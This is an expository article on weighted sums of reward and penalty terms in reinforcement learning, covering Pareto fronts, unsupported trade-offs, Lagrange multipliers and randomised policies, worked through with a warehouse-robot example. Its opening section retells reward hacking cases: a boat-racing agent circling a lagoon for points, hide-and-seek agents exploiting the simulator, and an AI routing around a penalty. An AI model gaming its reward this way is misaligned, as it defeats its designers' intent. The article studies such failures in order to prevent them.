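# Weighted sums of reward and penalty terms, and which trade-offs they can reach

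## What does a designer decide by adding a penalty to a reward?

A weighted sum of reward and penalty terms combines several measurements of an AI system's behaviour into a single score. The designer measures how much the system achieves and how much harm it does, multiplies each measurement by a fixed number, and adds the results, with a minus sign in front of the harm. This is called linear scalarization, "linear" because it only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds, and "scalarization" because it turns several numbers into one. The practice is much older than AI safety. Emmerich and Deutz (2025), in *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making*, note that people with several objectives have traditionally reduced them to one.

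In AI the usual setting is reinforcement learning, where a system, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much as it can of a numerical signal, the reward. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, give the example of a cleaning robot that gains reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and loses reward for breaking it. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each situation. It is randomised if it uses chance and deterministic otherwise. The return of a policy is the total reward it collects over a run, and the total penalty is also called a return. Because runs vary (a person steps into the aisle, a box slips), designers compare policies by expected return, the average over runs.

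### Why designers reach for a penalty

Designers mostly add a penalty because the first reward turned out to be wrong. In one case that Dharna and colleagues collect, researchers trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, using the game's score as the reward. They assumed that a high score meant a well-run race, but the score came from hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there indefinitely. It caught fire and rammed other boats, yet scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. A reward like this one, which leaves out or misstates something its designer cares about, is called a misspecified objective.

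*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) explains why such mistakes are easy to make. A reward has to cover both the task and everything around it that the agent should leave alone. Designers think hard about the task because it is their reason for building the agent, but the rest of the world is open-ended and nobody lists all of it.

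According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), designers commonly write a proxy reward (a stand-in for what they really want), train an agent on it, watch what the agent does, then edit the reward by hand to remove the unwanted incentive. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, describe the same process for managing a reservoir with a power plant. The engineer sets a large penalty for floods, a reward for each step's power output and a penalty for each step in which irrigation falls short, then runs the agent and adjusts these values until its behaviour looks acceptable. They object that this process tries only a few of the possible reward and penalty values, and that the policy it ends on can be arbitrarily far from the best one available.

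The loop is also close to universal, at least in autonomous driving. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) asked researchers how they had arrived at their published driving rewards. All eight groups that described their process had written a linear reward function, then adjusted its weights or terms by trial and error until they were satisfied with how the car drove.

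Patches do remove the behaviour they target. In a hide-and-seek experiment that Dharna and colleagues retell, the playground at first had no edge, and the hiding team learned to grab a wall and run away behind it forever. The researchers fenced the area and added a reward term that punished agents for how far they strayed outside it. The running away stopped, but the agents went on to find other exploits in the simulator that the penalty did not address. Seekers rode on top of boxes to reach the hiders' shelter, and hiders pushed ramps through the boundary wall so that the seekers could not use them.

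*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, warns that if a designer penalises the act an optimiser ranks first, its new first choice may be the most similar act that the penalty doesn't cover. In the article's thought experiment, programmers penalise a happiness-maximising AI for giving people heroin, and it gives them cocaine instead.

### The weight is an exchange rate

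Suppose, though, that the penalty does measure the harm the designer has in mind. There is still a number to choose. With one reward and one penalty, the score of a policy is

R − λC

where R is the expected return in reward, C is the expected harm as the designer measures it, and λ (lambda) is the weight, a fixed number of zero or more. Training searches for the policy with the highest score.

The weight λ is measured in units of reward per unit of harm. If a warehouse counts its reward in deliveries and its harm in points of damage, then λ = 0.5 means that one point of damage cancels half a delivery. If each point is redefined to represent half as much damage, the same dented shelf counts for twice as many points, and the same λ subtracts twice as much reward for it. Such a coefficient depends on the scales of the quantities it joins, so Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) warn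 in *Position* that it has no meaning on its own.

Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, compare weights to market prices. A mine yields several minerals, each with a price per kilo, and the weighted sum is the total money value of what is mined. This works for minerals because a kilo sells for the same price whichever pit it came from and however many kilos came before it. A designer who puts a weight on harm makes the same assumption about harm, where it is much less obvious. The tenth point of damage reduces the total by as much as the first, and a point counts the same in an empty aisle at night as in a crowded one at noon (unless the designer builds the difference into the measure of harm).

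The penalty per point of damage is also finite, so enough reward can outweigh any amount of harm. At λ = 0.5, a policy that does 1,000 points of damage and makes more than 500 deliveries outscores one that stands still and does no damage. Raising λ to 50 moves the break-even point to 50,000 deliveries but still doesn't forbid the damage. If the warehouse never has that many parcels to deliver, the robot will behave as if the damage were forbidden, but only while parcels stay scarce. OpenAI gave a similar example when it released *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated tasks for safety research. In the example, a self-driving car earns money for each completed trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine beforehand and the pay per trip is high enough, reckless driving is the profitable policy. OpenAI adds that it had seen agents behave this way in training.

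Designers can get the price wrong by a very large factor without noticing. Knox and colleagues worked out what published driving rewards implied about acceptable crash rates, by looking for the point of indifference between driving and staying parked. Take the simplest case, in which an arrival earns 1, a parked car earns 0, and a trip that ends in a crash earns nothing and costs λ. If the car arrives with probability p, driving has an expected score of p − (1 − p)λ, which equals the parked car's zero when

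λ = p / (1 − p).

The weight on the crash penalty is the number of successful trips needed to offset one crash. Even with a penalty of 99 times the value of a trip, a car that crashes on one trip in a hundred breaks even. If trips are 10 km long and crashes happen halfway, that is about one crash every 1,000 km.

The published rewards did much worse than this. Knox and colleagues had enough detail to evaluate nine of them. Seven gave a higher return to a drive that crashes halfway than to a car that never leaves its parking place, so under those seven no crash rate at all would have been reason to stay at home. None of the nine required safer driving than that of a drunk American aged 16 or 17. The strictest would have approved of a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the authors' rough estimate for such a driver. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, and the authors exempt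 it from real-world standards.)

A small collision penalty can help early in training. The policy crashes constantly at that stage, and if the penalty is too large, its best option is to stay still, so it stops learning. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say the designer can start from a better policy, or start with a low weight on collisions and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. Either way, the designer has to state the true value, and a weight tuned until the car drove well in a simulator is unlikely to match it.

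A designer who adds a penalty to a reward decides how much reward justifies a unit of harm, even if they don't think of it as a decision. The same rate applies everywhere and at any scale. Hayes and colleagues object that the wrong person usually makes this decision. An engineer who sets the weights for the reservoir is guessing both what the government wants and how the agent's behaviour will respond to the weights.

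The same form of score appears wherever a system has a job to do and something to avoid. Penalties for side effects subtract λ times a measure of how far the agent has moved the world from a baseline, such as the state it would be in had the agent done nothing. Lindner and colleagues treat most proposals in that literature as variants of this formula. In robotics the penalty is for unsafe behavior, and robots in Safety Gym receive one, separate from their task reward, each time they run into clutter. In language model training, the reward might stand for helpfulness and the penalty for unsafe responses. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a developer who wanted no unsafe responses may then get a model that produces a few of them in return for a modest gain in helpfulness, a trade-off that isn't explicit in the written objective.

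Adding a penalty is appealing partly because it is convenient. The score is a weighted sum, so a designer can subtract λ times the harm from the reward at each step, and the total over a run is R − λC. The result is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with one reward, which, as Roijers and colleagues note, standard methods can solve. Ramirez and colleagues list similar advantages for deep learning in general, including that the extra term adds very little computation to each training step.

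Another, more principled defence is the reward hypothesis, which Roijers and colleagues attribute to Richard Sutton. According to this hypothesis, all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of a single reward signal. Even if that is true, it guarantees only that a suitable signal exists, not that a designer can build it as a weighted sum of the available measures of reward and harm.

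### A warehouse robot with three policies

For example, a robot that carries parcels around a warehouse might have exactly three deterministic policies to choose from. The figures are averages over many shifts.

| Policy | Deliveries (R) | Harm (C) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 12 | 10 |
| Careful | 6 | 4 |
| Slow | 4 | 0 |

Written as (deliveries, harm), the three outcomes are (12, 10), (6, 4) and (4, 0). One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every term and strictly better on at least one. No policy here dominates any other. Moving from slow to careful gains two deliveries and adds four points of harm. Moving from careful to fast gains six deliveries and adds six points, and going straight from slow to fast gains eight and adds ten. More deliveries always come with more harm. (A fourth policy with an outcome of (5, 6) would be a different matter. Careful delivers more than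 that and does less harm, so nobody who cared about these two quantities alone would have any use for it.)

An option is Pareto-optimal when no other available option is better on one term without being worse on another. The outcomes of all the Pareto-optimal options form the Pareto front. Fast, careful and slow are all on it, so the designer can't use dominance to choose between them. The designer has to judge how many deliveries a point of harm is worth, and λ is one way to express that judgment.

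On a graph with harm on the horizontal axis and deliveries on the vertical axis, better outcomes lie towards the top left. Slow is at (0, 4), careful is at (4, 6), and fast is at (10, 12). The Pareto front consists of only these three points, which rise to the right.

If you stretched a rubber band around the dots, the band and everything inside it would form their convex hull, the smallest set that contains the dots and the straight line between any two of its points. This is the geometric meaning; Roijers and colleagues caution that research on multi-objective problems often uses the term for only those points that are best under some choice of weights. With three dots, the hull is a thin triangle. Its upper-left edge, which faces the better outcomes, runs straight from slow to fast. Careful, the remaining corner, lies slightly below that edge, so no value of λ can reach it.

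## Which trade-offs can a weighted sum reach, and why does it miss the rest?

A designer could reasonably want the compromise that careful driving offers, but no weight selects it. With a weight of λ, fast scores 12 − 10λ, careful scores 6 − 4λ and slow scores 4. Careful beats slow only if 6 − 4λ > 4, which means λ < 0.5. It beats fast only if 6 − 4λ > 12 − 10λ, which means λ > 1, so no value of λ satisfies both conditions.

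| λ | Fast | Careful | Slow | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 8 | 4.4 | 4 | Fast |
| 0.6 | 6 | 3.6 | 4 | Fast |
| 0.8 | 4 | 2.8 | 4 | Fast and slow tie |
| 1.0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | Slow |
| 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 4 | Slow |

Fast has the highest score for every λ below 0.8, and slow for every λ above it. Between 0.5 and 1, careful comes last. (A tiny change of weight around 0.8 moves the robot from ten points of harm to none, which is a separate problem for anyone tuning λ.)

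A weighted sum can select a compromise like careful driving if it makes enough deliveries for the harm it causes. Suppose the robot gets better at careful driving and makes nine deliveries for the same four points of harm. Its score is then 9 − 4λ, which beats slow when λ is below 1.25 and fast when λ is above 0.5, so any weight between 0.5 and 1.25 selects careful driving.

### What a positive weight guarantees

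As long as λ is greater than zero, any policy with the highest score is Pareto-optimal, so tuning λ never leads the designer to choose a policy when another is better on one term and no worse on the other.

To prove this, suppose that a policy P has the highest score but is not Pareto-optimal. Then some available policy Q is at least as good as P on both reward and harm, and better on at least one of them. Both weights are positive, so Q scores higher than P, which contradicts the assumption that P has the highest score. The same argument works for any number of terms if every weight is positive, and it needs no assumption about the shape of the set of outcomes. It does assume that training finds the policy with the highest score.

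The proof fails if a weight is zero, because improving that term no longer changes the score. If the warehouse also had a reckless policy, with 12 deliveries and 15 points of harm, it would tie with fast at λ = 0, and training could return either. If a designer instead put all the weight on harm and none on deliveries, a robot that never leaves its charging dock would tie with slow, since neither does any harm. With a zero weight, the winner is still weakly Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other option is strictly better on every term (De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder, 2026, *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization*). The docked robot is weakly Pareto-optimal because no option can do less than zero harm.

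### Pushing a line until it leaves the outcomes behind

On the warehouse graph, all outcomes with the same score k satisfy

R = k + λC,

which is a straight line of slope λ that meets the vertical axis at k. A higher score means a higher line with the same tilt. To find the best policy for a given λ, draw a line with that slope and push it upwards until it is about to lose contact with the last available outcome. Jakob and Blume (2014), in *Pareto Optimization or Cascaded Weighted Sum*, draw the same picture for a smooth set of outcomes, where the line ends up as a tangent.

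The line through slow and fast rises eight deliveries over ten points of harm, so its slope is 0.8, the weight at which the two policies tie. At a harm of 4, the line is at 4 + 0.8 × 4 = 7.2 deliveries. Careful makes six, so it lies 1.2 below the line. As a flatter line moves up, the last policy it touches is fast, and for a steeper line it is slow. In either case, the line has already passed careful.

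With nine deliveries, careful lies 1.8 above the line. The upper-left side of the convex hull then has two edges, one from slow to careful with a slope of 1.25 and one from careful to fast with a slope of 0.5. These slopes match the two numbers from the algebra. A corner maximises the weighted sum exactly when the weight lies between the slopes of its two neighbouring edges.

Mathematicians call a Pareto-optimal outcome supported if it is best for at least one choice of weights, and unsupported otherwise. Careful is unsupported at six deliveries and supported at nine. *Grouping Strategies on Two-Phase Methods for Bi-objective Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) also separates supported outcomes at the corners of the hull from those partway along an edge. If careful made 7.2 deliveries, it would be on the edge, where it would tie with both fast and slow at λ = 0.8 and lose at every other weight.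 A designer would then get it only if the algorithm chose careful when breaking the tie.

A finer search over weights won't find unsupported outcomes. Bachtler (2026) proves in *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation* that the weights for which a given outcome is optimal always form a convex set, which for a single λ is an interval. If the fast policy is best at λ = 0.2 and at λ = 0.7, it is also best at every value between them, so the designer can skip those runs.

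Positive weights find only the available outcomes on the Pareto side of the convex hull's boundary, where it faces more reward and less harm. In the original warehouse, careful is also a corner of the hull, but positive weights can't reach it because it is on the side that faces fewer deliveries and more harm. The points along the edge between slow and fast are on the Pareto side, but no policy in the warehouse produces them unless the robot may choose between policies at random.

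### When every Pareto-optimal outcome has a weight

For some problems, every Pareto-optimal outcome maximises some weighted sum, though one of the weights may have to be zero. This holds when the set of achievable outcomes, together with every outcome that one of them dominates, is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. In the warehouse, the dominated outcomes are those below and to the right of an achievable point.

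The proof reverses the picture of the moving line:

1. Take a Pareto-optimal outcome P and shade the region of outcomes that would have both more reward and less harm than P. It is a quadrant with its corner at P.
2. The enlarged set has no point in the quadrant, since otherwise P would not be Pareto-optimal.
3. The quadrant and the enlarged set are both convex and do not overlap, so a standard theorem says that some straight line separates them. P is in the enlarged set and at the tip of the quadrant, so the line goes through P.
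4. The line cannot slope downwards to the right, because it would then cut through the quadrant. It is level, rising or vertical.
5. Its slope is the weight. No achievable outcome lies above the line, so P has the highest score. A level line means no weight on harm, and a vertical one means no weight on reward.

Dents in the achievable set that face the bottom right are harmless. Adding the dominated outcomes matters because it fills in those dents and leaves the ones on the Pareto side.

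De Weer and colleagues give a sufficient condition for the enlarged set to be convex. For reward and harm, it requires that any blend of two designs also be a possible design, with at least the average of their rewards and at most the average of their harms. Ramirez and colleagues point out that deep learning rarely meets this condition. The warehouse doesn't meet it either, because its enlarged set is a staircase with three steps, which isn't convex. This is true even when the careful policy makes nine deliveries and all three policies are supported. Convexity is enough to make every Pareto-optimal outcome reachable, but a particular outcome can be reachable without it.

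Some Pareto-optimal points can be reached only by giving an objective zero weight. *Proper Efficiency and the Theory of Vector Maximization* (Geoffrion, 1967) gives an example with two objectives, x² and −x³, where x is zero or more. Suppose x is a robot's speed, x² its reward and x³ its harm. Standing still is Pareto-optimal, since every other speed does some harm. But the score x² − λx³ is positive at any speed between zero and 1/λ, so for every finite λ some slow speed scores higher than standing still. The best speed is 2/(3λ), which is about 0.067 when λ = 10 and 0.0067 when λ = 100, so raising λ slows the robot but never stops it. If reward is plotted against harm, the only line that touches the curve at the standstill point is vertical, which corresponds to putting all the weight on harm and none on reward.

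Geoffrion called outcomes like the standstill improperly efficient, because setting off at a very low speed x gains x² in reward for x³ in harm, and the ratio, 1/x, has no upper limit as x shrinks. At a properly efficient outcome, such ratios have a limit. Geoffrion proved that a weighted sum with positive weights always gives a properly efficient outcome. With a reward and one penalty of weight λ, the limit is the larger of λ and 1/λ. If one more point of harm could add more than λ in reward, the policy would not have had the highest score. When the set of options is convex and every objective is concave, positive weights also reach every properly efficient outcome.

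Missing the improper outcomes is then a small loss. Geoffrion combined this converse with a result by Arrow, Barankin and Blackwell to show that, if the objectives are also continuous and the set of options is closed, every improper outcome is the limit of proper ones. A designer can therefore get as close as they like to an improper outcome by pushing the weights towards an extreme, as with the crawling robot. Linear problems don't have even this exception, because every Pareto-optimal solution is optimal for some set of strictly positive weights, according to a 1974 theorem by Isermann cited in *On Supportedness in Multi-Objective Combinatorial Optimization* (Könen and Stiglmayr, 2025).

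Definitions of "supported" differ in whether they allow zero weights. Suppose the warehouse also measures energy, and all three policies use the same amount. If the designer puts all the weight on energy, the three policies tie, and careful becomes one of the winners. Könen and Stiglmayr call an outcome that needs a zero weight "weakly supported" and reserve "supported" for positive weights. *An adjacency-based algorithm for computing all extreme-supported non-dominated points* (2026) notes that the definitions agree when there are only two objectives and a finite list of combinations to choose from.

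These results are decades old. *Optimality and non-scalar-valued performance criteria* (Zadeh, 1963), a two-page note in a control engineering journal, is an early work on systems with more than one measure of performance. Geoffrion refined Kuhn and Tucker's 1950 definition of proper efficiency in a RAND Corporation memorandum that became a journal article in 1968. By the 1990s, engineers routinely drew Pareto fronts by solving a problem repeatedly with different weights. In *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, Das and Dennis (1997) examined what goes wrong with this method and observed that evenly spaced weights don't give evenly spaced outcomes. When De Weer and colleagues later reviewed their own field, topology optimization (software that decides where to put material in a structure), they found that most published Pareto curves still came from either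 weighted sums or constraints.

### A front with only two reachable points

A weighted sum can miss trade-offs even when the options form a continuous range. Ramirez and colleagues adapt an example in which the task is to choose x between 0 and π/2 to minimise cos x while keeping sin x at or below a limit ε between 0 and 1. Here cos x is the loss and sin x is the harm. As x grows, the loss falls and the harm rises, so every x in the range is Pareto-optimal. The best choice within the limit is x = arcsin ε, where the harm equals ε. With ε = 0.6, the loss there is 0.8.

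Now replace the limit with a fixed penalty and minimise

cos x + c sin x.

For any c ≥ 0, this function is concave on the range, so its lowest value is at one end. The total is 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. If c is below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where the harm is 1 and exceeds any limit below 1. If c is above 1, the minimum is at x = 0, where there is no harm but the loss is at its highest. If c = 1, the two ends tie. Only two of the infinitely many Pareto-optimal outcomes are supported.

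Taking the coefficient from theory does not help either. Constrained problems like this one have a Lagrange multiplier, a weight on the constraint that makes the slopes of the objective and the weighted constraint cancel at the solution. In this example it is ε/√(1 − ε²), or 0.75 when ε = 0.6. Setting c to 0.75 still returns x = π/2. The penalised total is 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 1.25 at the desired solution, against 1 at one end of the range and 0.75 at the other. With this coefficient the slope at the desired solution is zero, but the total is at its maximum there, so the desired solution scores worse than any other point in the range.

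A learning algorithm that moves downhill from that spot slides to one end or the other, depending on which side it starts. If it starts at x = 0.5 it goes to x = 0 and stays there, although the other end has a lower total. (Ramirez and colleagues do recover the constrained solution by letting an algorithm adjust the multiplier during training, with enough damping.)

### Where the dents come from

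Dents in the front also occur in real problems. De Weer and colleagues found them in the design of load-bearing structures, with objectives such as low material use and high stiffness. Their explanation is that a problem often has several families of design, each with its own local trade-off curve. The overall front consists of the best stretches of these curves. Where the best design switches from one family to another, the front can have a dent or a gap, even if both families have smooth, convex curves. As the weight changes, the design that optimizes the weighted sum jumps from one family to the other and skips the stretch of the front around the switch.

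*Mapping locally nondominated curves in multiobjective topology optimization of compliance and volume* (2026) points out that a weighted sum can still approximate trade-offs inside a dent when the solver finds only a local optimum, a design better than its neighbours but not the best overall. This matters for neural networks, because their training rarely guarantees a global optimum. A warehouse robot might settle on careful driving because small changes to its behaviour all lowered its score. But a designer couldn't count on that, because training from a different starting point at the same λ could end in fast or slow driving, and a better algorithm would make careful driving less likely.

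The missing outcomes matter most when the designer has a particular limit in mind. Kumar and Vladimirsky (2018), in *An Efficient Method for Multiobjective Optimal Control*, discuss path-planning problems such as reaching a target as fast as possible on a given amount of fuel. An earlier method took a weighted average of the competing costs and varied the weights until a path met all the limits. Kumar and Vladimirsky object that this can select a worse path than necessary, since weights reach only the convex part of the front. In the warehouse, suppose the owner will accept at most five points of harm. Raising λ past 0.8 gives slow, which respects the limit and makes four deliveries, even though careful also respects it and makes six.

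### How many outcomes are unsupported?

When the options are combinations of separate choices, a weighted sum can miss almost all of the trade-offs. The standard example is the knapsack problem, in which someone packs the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. In a simpler related problem, the warehouse robot can accept any combination of ten extra jobs, with harms of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512. A job with harm h earns a reward of 20h + 1.

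The 1,024 combinations each have a different total harm, from 0 to 1,023. The total reward is 20 times the total harm plus the number of jobs. One more point of harm adds 20 to the reward and subtracts at most 8 for lost jobs, so more harm always brings more reward. All 1,024 outcomes are therefore Pareto-optimal.

With a weight of λ, the robot gains by accepting a job only if 20h + 1 is more than λh, which means λ is below 20 + 1/h. As λ rises from 20 to 21, the robot drops the jobs one at a time, starting with the most harmful. This produces only 11 outcomes, from accepting all ten jobs to accepting none. The other 1,013 outcomes, about 99 per cent of the total, are unsupported. An owner willing to accept 1,000 points of harm would have to settle for 511, because the robot drops the job with a harm of 512 first. With n jobs of this kind, weights can reach n + 1 of the 2ⁿ outcomes. *Biobjective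 optimization with M-convex functions* (2025) notes more generally that the number of unsupported outcomes may grow exponentially with the size of a combinatorial problem.

These jobs were chosen to make the count easy and the gap large, but Könen and Stiglmayr report that unsupported outcomes typically outnumber supported ones in combinatorial problems. They trace this observation to a 1998 study by Visée and colleagues.

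The missing outcomes may matter less than their number suggests. Sayın (2024), in *Supported nondominated points as a representation of the nondominated set*, tested knapsack and assignment problems and found that the supported outcomes represented the whole front well despite being fewer. Könen and Stiglmayr (2026), in *Supportedness in Multi-Objective Minimum Cost Flow Problem*, found that the full set of supported outcomes also did well in network flow problems, but the corners alone did much worse when the connections had large capacities. A designer who solves one weighted sum after another will mostly find corners, because the supported outcomes between them can only tie for the best weighted sum.

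One measure in the network study is the hypervolume ratio, which compares how much of the graph a selection of outcomes dominates with how much the whole front dominates. The ratio can be high even when the selection leaves out the outcome a designer wants. In the original warehouse, if we count harm up to 12 and deliveries from zero, the slow and fast policies alone dominate 64 of the 76 units of area that all three policies dominate. The ratio is therefore 84 per cent, even though the selection leaves out the only policy between the two extremes.

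## Does randomising between policies close the gap?

Randomising closes the gap on average. If the warehouse robot picks its policy at random before each shift, fast with a 40 per cent chance and slow otherwise, it makes 0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 4 = 7.2 deliveries on average and does 0.4 × 10 = 4 points of harm. Careful driving does the same harm but makes 1.2 fewer deliveries. Any share of fast shifts from 25 to 40 per cent is better than careful on at least one average and no worse on the other. If the robot may choose at random, careful is therefore no longer Pareto-optimal, and nothing is lost when a weighted sum fails to select it.

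Randomising also helps in the cosine example, where a fixed penalty could reach only the two ends of the range. Choosing x = π/2 with probability 0.6 and x = 0 otherwise gives an average harm of 0.6, which is the limit, and an average loss of 0.4, which is half the loss of the best single value of x.

### Why expected returns form a convex set

Researchers usually model an agent's task as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states and a set of actions. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. The process is finite if both sets are finite.

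The occupancy measure of a policy records how often, on average, the policy visits each state and takes each action there. (If later rewards count for less than earlier ones, so do later visits.) Write ν(s, a) for the entry for state s and action a. If that action earns a reward of r(s, a) and does harm c(s, a), then

R = Σ ν(s, a) r(s, a) and C = Σ ν(s, a) c(s, a),

where each sum runs over all pairs of state and action. Both totals are linear in the occupancy measure. Suppose all the harm in the warehouse comes from driving fast through crowded aisles, at half a point per minute. The fast policy spends 20 minutes of each shift doing this and the slow policy none, so they do 10 points and 0. The 40/60 mixture averages 8 minutes, which makes 4 points.

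Szepesvári (2020), in the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, uses occupancy measures to show that a policy without memory can reproduce any such blend. The argument has three steps:

1. Visits have to balance. An agent enters a state as often as it occupies it, if we count starting there as entering. These conditions are linear equations, so if two occupancy measures satisfy them, any blend of the two does as well.
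2. Any list of non-negative numbers that balances corresponds to a policy. In state s, the agent takes action a with probability ν(s, a)/ν(s), where ν(s) is the total for that state. The occupancy measure of this policy is the list itself.
3. Expected returns are linear in the occupancy measure, so the returns of the blended policy lie on the straight line between the returns of the two original policies.

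The expected returns of all randomised policies therefore form a convex set, so every Pareto-optimal expected return is best for some choice of weights, by the separating-line proof in the previous section.

Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, consider an agent that runs indefinitely and, whatever fixed rule it follows, ends up circulating within a single group of states. The set of average outcomes is a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and the Pareto front is part of its surface. The corners correspond to deterministic policies, and each Pareto-optimal corner is best for some strictly positive weights. Changing the action in one state at a time is enough to move along the front from corner to corner, and the points in between need randomisation only in that state. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for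 Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) gives the corresponding result for agents that discount later rewards.

The probability of choosing a policy's action in that state generally differs from that policy's share of the blend. Suppose a robot is at a junction in 30 per cent of its steps under a fast policy and 10 per cent under a slow one, and the policies differ only there. To match a blend that is 40 per cent fast, the robot has to choose the fast action on two thirds of its visits, by the formula of Luo and Pappas. The fraction is higher than 40 per cent because the robot returns to the junction sooner after a fast choice, so each fast choice takes up less time than a slow one.

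*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Herman and Yu, 2023) presents the convexity result as a correction. It says that for more than a decade researchers believed the set of expected returns was irregular in shape, and so blamed weighted sums for missing parts of the front. It cites Roijers and colleagues and Hayes and colleagues as examples. The disagreement is smaller than this suggests, because Hayes and colleagues also say that mixtures of the policies found by weighted sums can build the whole front if randomised policies are acceptable. The gap exists only when policies must be deterministic. Earlier researchers had proved convexity for policies with memory and for mixtures that choose a deterministic policy at the start. Lu and colleagues proved it for memoryless policies that randomise afresh in each state, and they acknowledge that this result also follows from older work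 on occupancy measures.

### Why a weight never singles out a mixture

A mixture of fast and slow lies on the edge between them, and its expected score is a weighted average of their scores, so it can at best tie for the highest score. At λ = 0.79 the 40/60 mixture scores 4.04 against 4.1 for fast, and at λ = 0.81 it scores 3.96 against 4 for slow. At the critical weight, λ = 0.8, fast, slow and every mixture of them tie, so maximising the weighted sum doesn't favour driving fast on 40 per cent of shifts over 5 or 95 per cent.

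Lu and colleagues make the same point about reinforcement learning generally. Although almost all Pareto-optimal returns need a randomised policy, almost all weights lead to a deterministic one. The exceptional weights are those at which a line or plane lies flat against a face of the polytope. A designer usually doesn't know those weights, and a tiny error in one moves the optimum to a corner. Even with the right weight, the algorithm could return any policy on that face.

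Szepesvári gives an example small enough to check by hand. An agent starts on the left with probability 0.75 and on the right otherwise, and only its first step counts towards the two reward signals. On the right, the agent can only stay, which earns 1 on both signals. On the left, it can stay, which earns 0 on both, or move right, which earns 1 on the first and loses 1 on the second. The task is to earn as much as possible on the first signal while keeping the expected value of the second at zero or more.

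If the agent stays left with probability p, it earns 1 − 0.75p on the first signal and 0.75p − 0.5 on the second. To meet the limit, p must be at least 2/3, and the first signal is highest when p is exactly 2/3.

| Chance of staying left | First signal | Second signal | Meets the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | No |
| 2/3 | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Yes |

A weighted sum combines the signals into one reward, the first plus λ times the second. Moving right from the left then earns 1 − λ, and staying earns 0. If λ is below 1, the agent always moves and breaks the limit. If λ is above 1, it always stays, which more than meets the limit but gives up half of the achievable reward. At λ = 1, every value of p has the same score.

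No single reward on these states and actions makes p = 2/3 the only optimum, because any reward either values staying and moving equally or values one more than the other. More generally, an ordinary Markov decision process with one reward always has a deterministic optimal policy. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy et al., 2021) extends the point to a broader class of goals that are convex functions of how often the agent visits each state and takes each action. These include constrained problems, imitating an expert and exploring as widely as possible. In general, a fixed reward for each state and action cannot express these goals.

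The best probability of staying also depends on how often the agent starts on the left. It is 1/3 if the agent starts there with probability 0.6, and 8/9 if it starts there with probability 0.9. This is because the limit applies to an average. Each start on the right produces a surplus on the second signal, which offsets some moves from the left, so an agent that starts on the right more often can move from the left with a higher probability. With one reward and no limit, the best action in a state does not depend on how likely the agent was to start there.

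The value λ = 1 is the Lagrange multiplier for this limit, but training on the weighted sum with the correct multiplier need not produce the desired solution. Here the desired solution is one of infinitely many that tie for the best weighted sum, and in the cosine example the desired solution was the worst point in the range. Szepesvári calls the belief that knowing the correct multiplier is enough the "scalarization fallacy" and compares it to rock-paper-scissors. If Alice knows that Bob picks each move with equal probability, every strategy gives her the same expected winnings, so knowing Bob's strategy doesn't tell her to randomise equally too. But if she plays anything else, Bob can change his strategy and exploit her.

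The same thing happens in a task that a real robot might have, with several limits. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021), an agent must spend at least a third of its time monitoring each of two regions, and should otherwise spend as much time as it can at a base. From the base it must go to one of the regions on the next step. From a region it can either stay or return to the base. The best it can do is spend a third of its time in each of the three places, which it achieves by choosing between its two available moves with equal probability at every step.

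A weighted sum gives a reward of 1 for each step at the base, λ₁ for each step in region 1 and λ₂ for each step in region 2. If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to the base as often as possible, which is half the time. The regions share the other half, so at least one of them gets a quarter of the time or less. If the larger weight is above 1, the agent goes to that region and never leaves. If both weights equal 1, every step gives the same reward, so every policy is optimal, including one that ignores a region. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the solutions of a constrained problem are always among the policies that are optimal at the correct multipliers. Here all policies are optimal at those multipliers, so the guarantee doesn't help to find the solutions.

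They argue that such ties must be common, because constrained problems often need a randomised policy, while a weighted sum always has a deterministic optimum. In those cases, the weighted problem at the correct multipliers has at least two solutions, and possibly only one of them solves the constrained problem.

### Getting the mixture anyway

A designer who wants the 40/60 mixture can build it without finding the critical weight. Train one robot at λ = 0.7, which gives fast, and another at λ = 0.9, which gives slow, and choose between them at random before each shift. The number 40 per cent comes from the owner's limit of four points of harm, divided by the ten points that fast driving does. No weight supplies it, so the designer has to state a limit, or something equivalent, in addition to running the weighted sum. (Algorithms that adjust the multiplier during training, or show it to the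 agent as part of its state, automate some of this.)

Little randomisation is needed. Szepesvári reports, from Eitan Altman's textbook on constrained problems, that a problem with n limits always has an optimal policy that randomises in at most n states. Luo and Pappas prove a related result for scoring rules that are not weighted sums. If the rule applies to average outcomes and always gives an improvement a higher score, the best policy mixes at most as many deterministic policies as there are objectives, so two are enough for one reward and one kind of harm.

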